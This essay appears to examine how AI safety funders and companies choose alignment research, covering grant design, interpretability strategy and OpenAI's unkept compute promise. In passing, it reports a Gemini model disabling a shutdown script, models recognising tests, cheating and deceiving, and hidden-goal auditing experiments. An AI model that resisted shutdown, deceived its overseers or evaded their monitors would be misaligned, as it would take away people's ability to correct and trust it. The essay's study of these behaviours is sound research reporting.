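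In 2026, Coefficient Giving seems to be doing more of the search for projects itself. MATS, a training programme that places people with the funder's technical team, describes this "active grantmaking" on its page *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Staff assess how important, neglected and tractable a possible project is, interview outside experts, and then pitch the work to people who might do it. In such cases the funder has a theory of change before anyone applies. Trainees may also draft part of a future call for proposals, so another list of research areas is probably coming.

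In its September 2026 call, *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving seeks founders to take on AI safety problems that nobody is currently responsible for. A founder needs to know who will use the organisation's work and why, so asking for a theory of change seems more natural here than in an application for research funding.

Coefficient Giving has explicitly asked for a theory of change from applicants working on AI governance, which covers laws, policies and institutions. In 2025 it said it would consider whether an applicant's theory of change justified the planned activities, along with the applicant's track record, judgement, awareness of risks, and costs. It invited expressions of interest through *Request for Proposals: AI Governance* until January 2026.

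### Can a funder expect most grants to fail and still ask for a case for impact?

Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, described its attitude to risk in his 2016 essay "Hits-based Giving". He compared philanthropy to venture capital, in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. He was open to grants with a 90 per cent chance of failure if success would be valuable enough.

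Hits-based giving still needs a case for impact. Suppose one project has an 80 per cent chance of producing a benefit worth 1, and another has a 5 per cent chance of producing a benefit worth 40. The expected values are 0.8 and 2, so the funder should choose the second project. But it can't estimate the benefit at 40 without an explanation of what success would change. A hits-based funder should therefore ask for a good account of the outcome. It should also accept that some steps on the way are unlikely, because reviewers who mark a proposal down for each one would reject the better project.

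The difficulty is that an applicant can write 400 as easily as 40. Karnofsky relied on staff who knew a field deeply and could make decisions without many people's approval. He also didn't expect Open Philanthropy to be able to justify every grant fully in writing, and critics of AI safety funders now complain about something similar.

A funder also needs many grants for this to work. If each has a 5 per cent chance of a large success and the chances are independent, the chance that none succeeds is 36 per cent with 20 grants and about 5 per cent with 60. But grants that share an assumption are not independent. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call accepted only projects that studied large language models or might plausibly help us understand them. That is a sensible bet on what the first dangerous systems will look like, but if it is wrong, most of the grants could fail together.

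### Funders that ask for less, and for other things

Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs the discussion site LessWrong, has built a funding system called Lightcone Commons in which applicants write very little. It grew out of the process used by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major source of money for AI safety. Applicants briefly give "the basic case for funding you" and can revise it whenever they like. Evaluators can recommend any organisation in the world, even one that hasn't applied. They also see applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, a well-known source of small AI safety grants.

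This approach assumes that written applications are poor evidence. Lightcone Commons tells donors that very few reliable signs distinguish good grants from bad ones, that even fewer are hard to game, and that applicants have a strong incentive to oversell themselves. The British academics who admitted exaggerating their impact probably had a similar incentive. So evaluators investigate the applicants and debate with each other, and donors can look at the evaluators' past recommendations before deciding whom to trust.

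The evaluator now has to judge how the work will help. Evaluators receive 2 per cent of the money that donors let them direct, or $20,000 for every $1 million. This pays for careful work, but it also rewards evaluators for persuading donors, whether or not their grants turn out well. Evaluators' track records should eventually correct for this, provided people can tell which alignment grants succeeded.

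Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, runs a more conventional programme. Its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* invited technical research to help people understand, predict and control the risks of the most advanced AI systems. Applicants have a wide choice of topic within that broad purpose.

AI companies give smaller grants. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-training service. It lists promising directions, with reasons, and deliberately leaves the list open. For example, the company suspects that some computer-security skills help defenders more than attackers, and wants to know whether training can improve only those skills. A researcher who takes up that question hardly needs to explain why it matters, and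 a five-step chain would be excessive for a grant of this size.

| Funder | First application | How it asks about impact | Size of grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | Up to 1,200 words in three main answers | Scores it, then helps shortlisted teams with a full theory of change | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 technical call | 300 words | Publishes its own reasons and may ask applicants to connect their work to them | $50,000 to $5 million |
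| Lightcone Commons | Short and optional | Leaves it to paid evaluators | Up to the donors |
| Thinking Machines Lab | A project that could use the credits | Gives reasons for the directions it suggests | Up to $50,000 in credits |

### How long does the money last?

Alignment grants for single projects are shorter than the NIH's ordinary grants and HHMI's seven-year awards. Open Philanthropy expected such projects to take six months to two years, and *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offered grants of one to three years.

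A researcher on a six-month grant soon has to look for more money. Under Open Philanthropy's 2025 timetable, an applicant could wait two weeks for a first reply, take the recommended six weeks to write a proposal, and wait about two months for a decision. To avoid a gap between two six-month grants, a researcher would have had to apply for the second by about the end of the second month of the first.

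Neither Open Philanthropy's call nor the Alignment Project's guidance states terms for renewal, and those terms could matter more than the length of each grant. A researcher who needs five years of support from two-year grants has to win renewal twice. If each renewal has an 80 per cent chance of success, the chance of staying funded throughout is 64 per cent. At the 45 per cent success rate of NIGMS's standard grants, it falls to about 20 per cent. A funder that wanted bolder research could publish the renewal rate it aims for, or promise some months of support to teams that are refused renewal, as HHMI does.

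Some alignment researchers have more security. Open Philanthropy also offered start-up money for new academic laboratories and general support for existing organisations, which leaves them free to change projects. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. An employee there can abandon a failed project without writing a new grant application. How far ahead an alignment researcher can plan therefore probably depends more on having an employer with general funding than on the terms of any project grant.

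Funders can change direction after researchers apply. In February 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it was closing its forecasting research fund while it still had proposals under review. It promised in its *Request for Proposals* to keep evaluating them, but expected to fund fewer than it had planned. This was not the applicants' fault, and a theory of change would not have protected them from it.

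A fall in the value of AI companies could do the same thing on a larger scale. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen, a co-founder of the funding platform Manifund, suspects that several of the biggest AI safety donors have much of their wealth tied to AI. He asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter got an estimate of 10 per cent from the AI model Claude but would have guessed higher.

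If 10 per cent is right and the risk stays constant, the chance of such a crash during a five-year award is about 23 per cent. A researcher on annual payments would have good reason to worry, so a funder in this position should pay long awards up front or set the money aside.

### Do AI safety funders judge grants too informally?

Some applicants complain that AI safety funders decide by intuition. In 2025, an advocacy group that several of the main funders had turned down objected that the rejection letters contained no scores and didn't explain how much each consideration had counted. It wanted funders to publish a points scheme, score every application against it, and give written reasons whenever they overruled the result. Government grant programmes for helping homeless people work this way, and applicants can often predict whether they will win.

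One grant maker thought that advocates would try to meet any target funders published, even by arranging lots of pointless meetings with officials. Another had once hoped to estimate how much each grant reduced the risk of catastrophe, but concluded that such estimates were too hard to get right and that funders mostly had to rely on their best guesses. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund scored applications from −5 to +5 and funded those with a high enough average. The fund had no shared criteria for these scores, which one manager defended as a way to include people with different principles.

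The complaint came from a rejected applicant and concerned political advocacy, so it is weak evidence about technical research. Its model also fits alignment badly, because nobody can measure how much risk an interpretability paper has removed the way an official can count the people a shelter has housed. Awarding points for papers or citations would push researchers further towards the easy problems that Wentworth complains about.

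But a funder can publish what it wants without assigning points to each criterion. The Alignment Project published five criteria, and Open Philanthropy published its reasons for each research area, so it would be wrong to say that either has no written criteria. Neither told applicants how much weight each consideration would carry. A theorist might reasonably want to know whether originality could make up for a vague pathway to impact, and applicants who aren't told are likely to guess cautiously.

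Some researchers seem to feel pushed towards caution. In *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026), Braun, an interpretability researcher, wrote that job and funding incentives are biased against ambition in AI safety. He thanked people who had tried ambitious directions that led nowhere. The post was popular on LessWrong, which shows that others share the feeling, but not which funder or rule is responsible.

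Another criticism is that funders ask about the wrong things. *Should AI Safety Funders Require Governance Documentation?*, a short post on a discussion forum, points out that application forms cover what researchers will do, what it will cost and what they have achieved, but not how a team chooses its projects, handles safety concerns or notices that it has drifted from its priorities. The post recommends requiring a written record of such decisions, as clinical trials do, and suggests that teams could use language models to produce it quickly.

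An alignment funder could learn more from how a team would notice that it is on the wrong track than from a five-step forecast. DeepMind's team needed a way to notice this during its work on sparse autoencoders. But a language model can now draft a written theory of change in minutes, so a funder can learn little about the team from it. A funder will learn more by talking to the researchers and asking which step they doubt most and what they would do if it failed.

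### What have past alignment grants produced?

There is much less public evidence on the results of alignment grants than on the results of HHMI or NIH funding. Manifund's *Trace* compiles public information on AI safety grants into one database, which shows who received money but not what it achieved. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy said it had seen many researchers move into safety and produce impactful work, but gave no figures. The Alignment Project announced its first grants less than a year ago, so it is too early to judge them.

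Experienced people disagree even about the value of whole lines of research. In reply to Braun, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, wrote that research into models' internal mechanisms had probably been bad for AI safety overall, because the people doing it could have done something more useful. He was glad that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit known for theoretical work, had pursued its ambitious ideas. Other researchers would reach the opposite conclusion about both. Braun had planned to list ambitious projects that deserved credit despite failing, but gave up because he wasn't comfortable choosing them without a more careful analysis.

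The Alignment Project would be a good place to start such an analysis. The institute could ask experts to rate the later work of the 60 funded teams and the 41 shortlisted teams that missed out, without telling the experts which teams had been funded, much as the NIH's evaluators did with the Pioneer Award. But the samples are small. If 20 per cent of the funded teams and 10 per cent of the others produced something important, that would be about 12 teams against 4, and a gap that size could easily arise by chance.

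A cheaper study would need no comparison group. The institute has a theory of change from each shortlisted team, written before the work began. In two or three years, it could go back to the funded teams and check which steps held, which failed, and whether the teams had predicted the failures. Carol Weiss originally wanted theories of change for a similar purpose, and funders would learn whether alignment researchers can forecast the path of their own work.

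## How do AI companies choose among alignment projects?

Much alignment research happens inside AI companies, where researchers don't apply for grants. A manager decides what each team works on and can change that within days, whereas an outside funder usually chooses once and then waits months or years for results.

A manager who can reassign people at any time has less need for a detailed plan. If the university team studying test recognition had worked at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, its manager could have let it look for the pattern for two weeks and then decided whether to continue. A bad theory of change would have cost two weeks of salaries instead of a two-year grant. But the manager could also have ended a promising project to move its staff to a product launch.

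Researchers at an AI company also work near the people who might use their research. The last two steps in the university team's chain depended on testers and managers at an outside company, whereas Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic could try its method on Claude Sonnet 4.5 during the audit before release. Even inside a company, those steps can fail. Sources told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI gave its staff nine days to test GPT-4o's safety before launch, which would leave little time to try a new method.

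Computing power is often the scarcest resource. Experiments on large models need specialised chips, which the company also needs to train and run its products, so an alignment team with plenty of staff may still be unable to run its main experiment. When OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, it argued that companies like itself are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power, but this is true only if their alignment teams get access to the chips.

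### Who should set the agenda?

Economists have studied when scientists should choose their own work and when a manager should. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) treats who chooses as the main difference between universities and firms. Scientists value freedom and will accept lower pay to have it. One study of job offers to new biology PhDs found substantially lower wages in jobs that let them pursue their own research or encouraged them to publish. But scientists who choose their own work may pick a fascinating problem that doesn't advance the goal.

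In the model, a project has to pass through several stages before it is worth anything. Let *p* be the chance that a stage succeeds if the scientist does the practical task, *V* the project's value once that stage has succeeded, and *z* the extra pay that would compensate a scientist for doing the practical task when they would rather do something else. The manager should take control when *pV* is greater than *z*. How often scientists would have chosen the practical task anyway doesn't affect this decision, because control adds both cost and value only when they would have chosen something else.

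Suppose the finished product is worth 100, each stage succeeds half the time, and *z* is 5. Ignoring later wages, the practical task is worth 100 × 0.5⁴, or 6.25, when four stages remain. This is more than *z*, so the manager should take control. When five stages remain, the task is worth about 3.1, which is less than *z*, so the scientist should be free to choose.

A scientist who ignores the practical task may also make discoveries, and the model's second version adds their expected value to *z*. If the scientist has a 10 per cent chance of finding something worth 100, the bar rises from 5 to 15, and the manager should wait to take control until only two stages remain. A firm that already owned the project would take control sooner, because it would ignore discoveries too far from a product to be worth pursuing at its wages.

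Universities matter in this account because they can promise not to take control later, which is harder for firms. Aghion and colleagues mention that 3M and Google have let some employees spend a day a week on their own research, but in the model, managers watch a project more closely as its payoff approaches, and employees have less freedom.

This suggests that work like the Sonnet 4.5 audit belongs inside a company, while the search for a general theory of how neural networks work belongs somewhere that gives researchers more freedom. However, the model leaves out computing power, which universities often can't afford. It also assumes that the manager wants the product to succeed and that the product's value can be measured in money. The public receives much of the benefit of alignment research, so a manager who cares mainly about profit may move alignment researchers away from alignment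 and onto the company's products.

A research manager's pay may affect which projects a company chooses. In *Innovation and Incentives*, Lerner and Wulf (2007) studied American companies, which began linking the pay of their heads of corporate research more closely to company performance in the late 1980s. Among firms with centralised research, those that gave the head of research more long-term incentives, such as stock options, had more heavily cited patents. This fits Manso's argument for rewarding late success. But companies that planned ambitious research might also have chosen that kind of pay, so the pay may not have caused the additional citations.

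Stock options give a head of research a reason to think several years ahead, but mostly about the company's value. They would reward good alignment work if customers or regulators punished unsafe products, but might discourage it if the work mainly delayed releases.

### Nineteen reasons to study a model's internals

Interpretability is the best-documented case of alignment researchers inside companies arguing about what to work on. While working at Anthropic, Nanda collected 19 arguments for the field in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022). For example, interpretability might let companies check models for misalignment before releasing them, let regulators require such checks, and help researchers find real cases of dangers that were still theoretical. Nanda also listed the possibility that the field could do without a theory of impact, since understanding these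 systems was surely going to help somehow.

Nanda wrote the list in one to three hours and asked a small discussion group to rate it. The group put speeding up other alignment research first, checking models for deception second, and checking finished models for misalignment third. About three and a half years later, Lindsey's group helped check Claude Sonnet 4.5 in roughly the third way. This is modest evidence that researchers can foresee some uses of their work. One success among 19 guesses would not be impressive by itself, but the discussion group had rated this one near the top. However, nothing on the list described the method that Lindsey's group used.

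Looking back at the list, Nanda was unsure how much researchers should think about theories of impact day to day. He thought it better to have several in mind than to work backwards from a "specific and fragile theory of change". An applicant who has to present a single theory can't easily follow this advice.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught courses on AI safety, went through the list in 2023 and rejected nearly all of it. He mainly objected that a simpler method would probably work better for almost any proposed use. If DeepMind announced that it had caught a model deceiving people, he expected that it would have done so mostly through ordinary prompting. He also doubted that researchers could find danger by listing everything a model represents, since a component that responds to pictures of guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at spotting weapons.

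Segerie thought students chose interpretability because it was fun and suited people with a mathematical background. At the end of one advanced training course in June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects were about interpretability. He was even more critical of the teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, and wanted them to write a plan of what they expected to achieve, in effect the kind of theory of change a funder would ask for.

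Segerie also worried that insights into how models work would help companies build more powerful ones. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford essay defending the field, inadvertently offers evidence for this. It answers the charge that the field has produced no major innovations by listing cases in which interpretability led to better models. A research manager would probably count those cases in the field's favour, whereas Segerie would count at least some of them as harm.

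### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

By late 2025, Nanda was leading Google DeepMind's shift from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to what his team called pragmatic interpretability. The team gave two main reasons in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The first was that models had begun to recognise tests, cheat on tasks and sometimes deceive people, so researchers could study behaviour they had previously had to imagine. The second was that attempts at complete reverse-engineering, by this team and others, had made disappointing progress.

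Some of the obstacles were technical. Sparse autoencoders reproduced a model's internal activity only approximately, and the errors showed no sign of disappearing. When researchers disabled one part of a model, other parts sometimes compensated, so the experiment didn't show what the disabled part had been doing. Most existing methods also worked poorly on large models that reason at length and use tools.

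The team learned most about sparse autoencoders by trying to use them on a task. It predicted that a classifier built from their components would perform better on unfamiliar data, because people could interpret the components. The classifier mostly did not. The autoencoders were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs that a model distinguishes people it has facts about from people it doesn't. The team cut back its work on them because they didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's investment.

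A focused project now begins with a theory of change. The team uses it to pick an intermediate goal, then picks a test task that it can attempt on today's models. If progress on the task stops reflecting progress toward the intermediate goal, the team changes the task. In one such task, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. Success would suggest that the colleagues' methods might uncover hidden goals in future models.

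Choosing a test task takes care even when the theory of change is clear. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, several changes to the model's internal activity stopped it from mentioning that it was in a test, but didn't lead it to misbehave. If the researchers had picked whichever change produced the most misbehaviour, they would have biased the rate of misbehaviour they wanted to measure. They needed to optimise for suppressing the model's awareness of the test, regardless of how much it then misbehaved.

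Exploratory projects can start without a test task but need one by the end of a fixed period, usually two weeks. A researcher who hasn't found one may extend the period once. The team also recommends stepping back every few days to ask what the main idea is, and talking at the end to someone outside the project. If the extension also lasts two weeks, a dead end takes four weeks, so a researcher can try about 13 directions in a year.

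The rule would have been too strict for Lindsey's group, which worked on the Assistant character for a month or two before it had a clear goal. DeepMind's team allows for this by treating two weeks as a point to check progress, and it accepts longer periods for work such as designing new kinds of model. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven research to do.

Short trials also let a team test Segerie's objection case by case. DeepMind's researchers wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. They read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about whether to finish its maths problems or obey. When they rewrote the instructions to make clear that the shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. They didn't need to examine the model's internals, as Segerie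 would have predicted.

With Sonnet 4.5, on the other hand, working on the model's internals revealed misbehaviour that the ordinary tests had missed. Segerie had doubted that changing a model's internal activity in this way could work reliably against deception, or that it even counted as interpretability. DeepMind's team partly agrees with him on the second point, since it no longer claims its programme is interpretability in the traditional sense. A company that can try both the simple method and the complicated one within a week doesn't have to settle this argument before it allocates staff.

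### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, a researcher on OpenAI's interpretability team, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argued that the goal should still be to fully understand how neural networks work. This was his own opinion, not necessarily his team's.

Gao compared pragmatic methods to finding a fault in a program by having it print messages as it runs. Each message gives only a little information, and together the messages can mislead. A debugger, which lets the programmer see exactly what the program is doing, often reveals several false assumptions at once. Gao expects a full understanding of a model to help in the same way when the model's behaviour fits several explanations, such as honest cooperation and a plan to deceive.

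Gao also thinks AGI will probably look very different from current models, so knowledge that applies only to today's models will have limited use. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working. DeepMind's team expects less change if AGI comes soon, so the two sides partly disagree about when AGI will arrive.

Gao wants research to have feedback, so he proposes measuring how well researchers understand a model by replacing parts of it with their explanation and checking whether the model still performs as well. The strictest versions of these tests give every existing method a score of zero, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. Teams also have an incentive to avoid stricter tests, because they would have less impressive results to publish. Gao proposes that the field give more credit for rigour.

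The weaker tests do show progress. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model works out which of two names should come next in a sentence. Their explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. Gao's team can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, some 250 times fewer.

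Gao acknowledges that the comparison favors the new method, because his team trained new models designed to be easy to interpret, while the earlier researchers explained an existing one. He guesses that the technique can be extended to existing models. He next aims to build a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, released in 2018. Researchers could learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2. DeepMind's team holds projects on models that small to a higher standard, because the models' quirks may not appear in larger ones.

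One commenter on Gao's post doubted that anyone could completely understand a large model, even in principle, because it contains far too much detail for a person to hold in mind. The commenter argued that taking one question at a time doesn't solve this, since being certain of any answer requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would change it. The commenter also couldn't see why Gao called the programme ambitious if he would settle for explanations that are merely much better than today's.

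A supporter of Gao replied, in effect, that there is a limit to what pragmatic methods can achieve. If a company uses a detector to decide how to train its models, training will tend to produce models that the detector can't read. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade, and would let the company correct the cause of a problem. The supporter thought a line of research should count as "promising" if it could produce useful results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

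DeepMind's team and Gao both have a theory of change and want regular feedback, but they disagree about which early results predict later success. After its experience with sparse autoencoders, the DeepMind team trusts only results on practical tasks. Gao thinks success on such tasks may not carry over to future systems. His argument is stronger the further away AGI is, but his measures would be more convincing if somebody showed that a model with a high score was also easier to make safe.

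### What has each approach produced since?

The pragmatic side has the more useful results, but its best examples date from 2025. Two are the work on Sonnet 4.5 and the shutdown script. In a third, DeepMind's team read records of Gemini 3 Pro's training and found that the model showed some awareness of being tested, along with odd signs of frustration. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the Sonnet 4.5 case to argue for the new approach. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reported Nanda's view that the most ambitious vision for the field is probably dead.

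Research that refers to Gao's post shows some of what the ambitious side did next. In January 2026, researchers released AlgZoo, a set of still uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). GPT-1, Gao's next target, has about 117 million. If models that small still lack explanations, the ambitious programme has a long way to go. People are still pursuing it, though. In June 2026, the organisers of a workshop on using statistical physics for ambitious interpretability published an account of the workshop.

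We can't conclude from this that DeepMind chose correctly. One year is enough to show whether a monitoring tool works, but not whether a ten-year programme will succeed. We also don't know how many researchers or chips each approach received in 2026. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people work on pragmatic interpretability across companies and universities. Without a similar count for the ambitious approach and a record of failed projects for both, a comparison of results would mostly favour the approach with more people and quicker projects.

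The companies' disagreement may be a good thing. One commenter welcomed researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trying different approaches, because the field learns more if both publish. An outside funder could create that variety on purpose, but nobody is in charge of it among companies, and it could disappear if one research leader changed their mind.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years. Less than a year later, both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded it.

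Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never got close to the promised amount. It received a much smaller share of OpenAI's ordinary computing budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but senior managers routinely refused. The team did publish research on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

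The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said publicly that it had sometimes struggled for computing power. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz later investigated OpenAI's leadership for the New Yorker, and Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) summarises their work. According to Tech Brew, they found that the team had received only about 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware. Together, these accounts make it very likely that OpenAI did not keep its promise in any ordinary sense.

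The promise was also hard to check. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20 per cent or spread it over the four years. To see how much this matters, suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power a year when it made the promise, and that this amount then doubled every year.

| What the promise could have meant | Year 1 (per cent of the company's total) | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
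|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 5 units every year | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team 1 per cent in the first year and still been on schedule, and nobody could have shown that it had broken the promise until the fourth year. The promise was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, so even on the most generous reading, the team's share of the total would have shrunk as the company grew.

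Manso's argument that exploration needs a believable long commitment applies here. OpenAI announced a four-year horizon, but the team had to compete for chips every three months. A two-year grant paid in advance by an outside funder would have been smaller but more secure. A better theory of change would probably not have helped, because Kahn's sources thought the team needed someone with influence at the top of the company. They said it lost that person when Sutskever, who had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, stopped working at OpenAI after Altman returned. One source disagreed about the timing and said the chip shortages had existed from the beginning.

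After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that safety work needed a "very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. DeepMind's interpretability team argues for much the same thing. The argument deserves more suspicion when it comes from executives, because research with quick results on current models is also the most likely to help the next product. DeepMind's researchers are more persuasive because they criticized their own earlier work and explained what had gone wrong with it.

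Many of the people who might have objected had left OpenAI. By August 2024, around half of its safety-focused staff had left over a few months, according to Fortune. When the New Yorker's reporters later asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a company representative seemed confused and replied, "That's not, like, a thing," according to Tech Brew. OpenAI still does alignment research, so the reply may have reflected a difference in vocabulary, but it doesn't suggest that the subject had a high profile there.

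### Anthropic's spread of projects

Anthropic has published something closer to a funder's theory of change. In a 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, it described a range of possibilities for how hard alignment might be. If alignment is easy, existing methods, such as training models on human feedback, will be nearly enough. If it is moderately hard, advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but a lot of careful research could prevent it. If no method will work, Anthropic thought its job would be to collect evidence of this and warn the world. It did not know which was true, so it planned a portfolio of projects that would help in different cases.

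A company with this kind of plan can support a project without asking each researcher to predict how AI will develop. The company must still decide how to divide its staff among the cases, and it would be a mistake to divide them according to how likely each case is. Suppose the chances are 40 per cent easy, 40 per cent intermediate and 20 per cent hard. One more research team might reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0 percentage points in the easy case, 2 in the intermediate case and 0.1 in the hard case. Its expected benefit is 0.82 percentage points, of which 0.80 comes from the intermediate case.

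On those numbers, nearly all the additional staff should work on problems of intermediate difficulty. The exception is research that helps people learn which case they are in. The Sonnet 4.5 audit did a little of this by showing that a model with a perfect score could still misbehave. Without the audit, Anthropic might have concluded from the score that alignment was easier than it is.

Anthropic also let researchers begin before they had explained every step. *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) says the company's interpretability team was focusing on superposition, in which a model stores many concepts in overlapping patterns, so a single neuron can have several unrelated meanings. The researchers acknowledged that it had often been unclear how they would get from this problem to understanding much larger models, and they wrote the essay to explain what they hoped for. Segerie read it and still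 thought the plan depended too much on lucky discoveries. The essay gave him something specific to criticise, which is one reason to write a theory of change even when the research is already under way.

### What the companies don't publish

Anthropic's statement lists kinds of research but not how many people or chips each one gets. OpenAI's promise included a number, but outsiders had no way to check it. DeepMind's interpretability team has explained its reasoning in unusual detail, but its account doesn't cover how the company decides between interpretability and other alignment research, or between alignment and everything else.

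The information that becomes public is probably unrepresentative. Companies like to announce successful projects, while journalists mostly hear from people who left unhappy. Neither is likely to mention a project that a manager quietly ended after three weeks, although companies may make most of their choices this way. We therefore can't tell whether managers who can redirect researchers every week drop bad ideas sooner than outside funders do, or whether they also drop more of the slow ideas that would have worked.

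Companies have good reason to keep some of this secret, since a detailed breakdown of computing power could reveal their plans for new models. But a company could safely publish what share of its alignment teams' requests for computing power it granted each year. It could also list the alignment projects it stopped, with a sentence explaining each decision, after a delay of a year or two.
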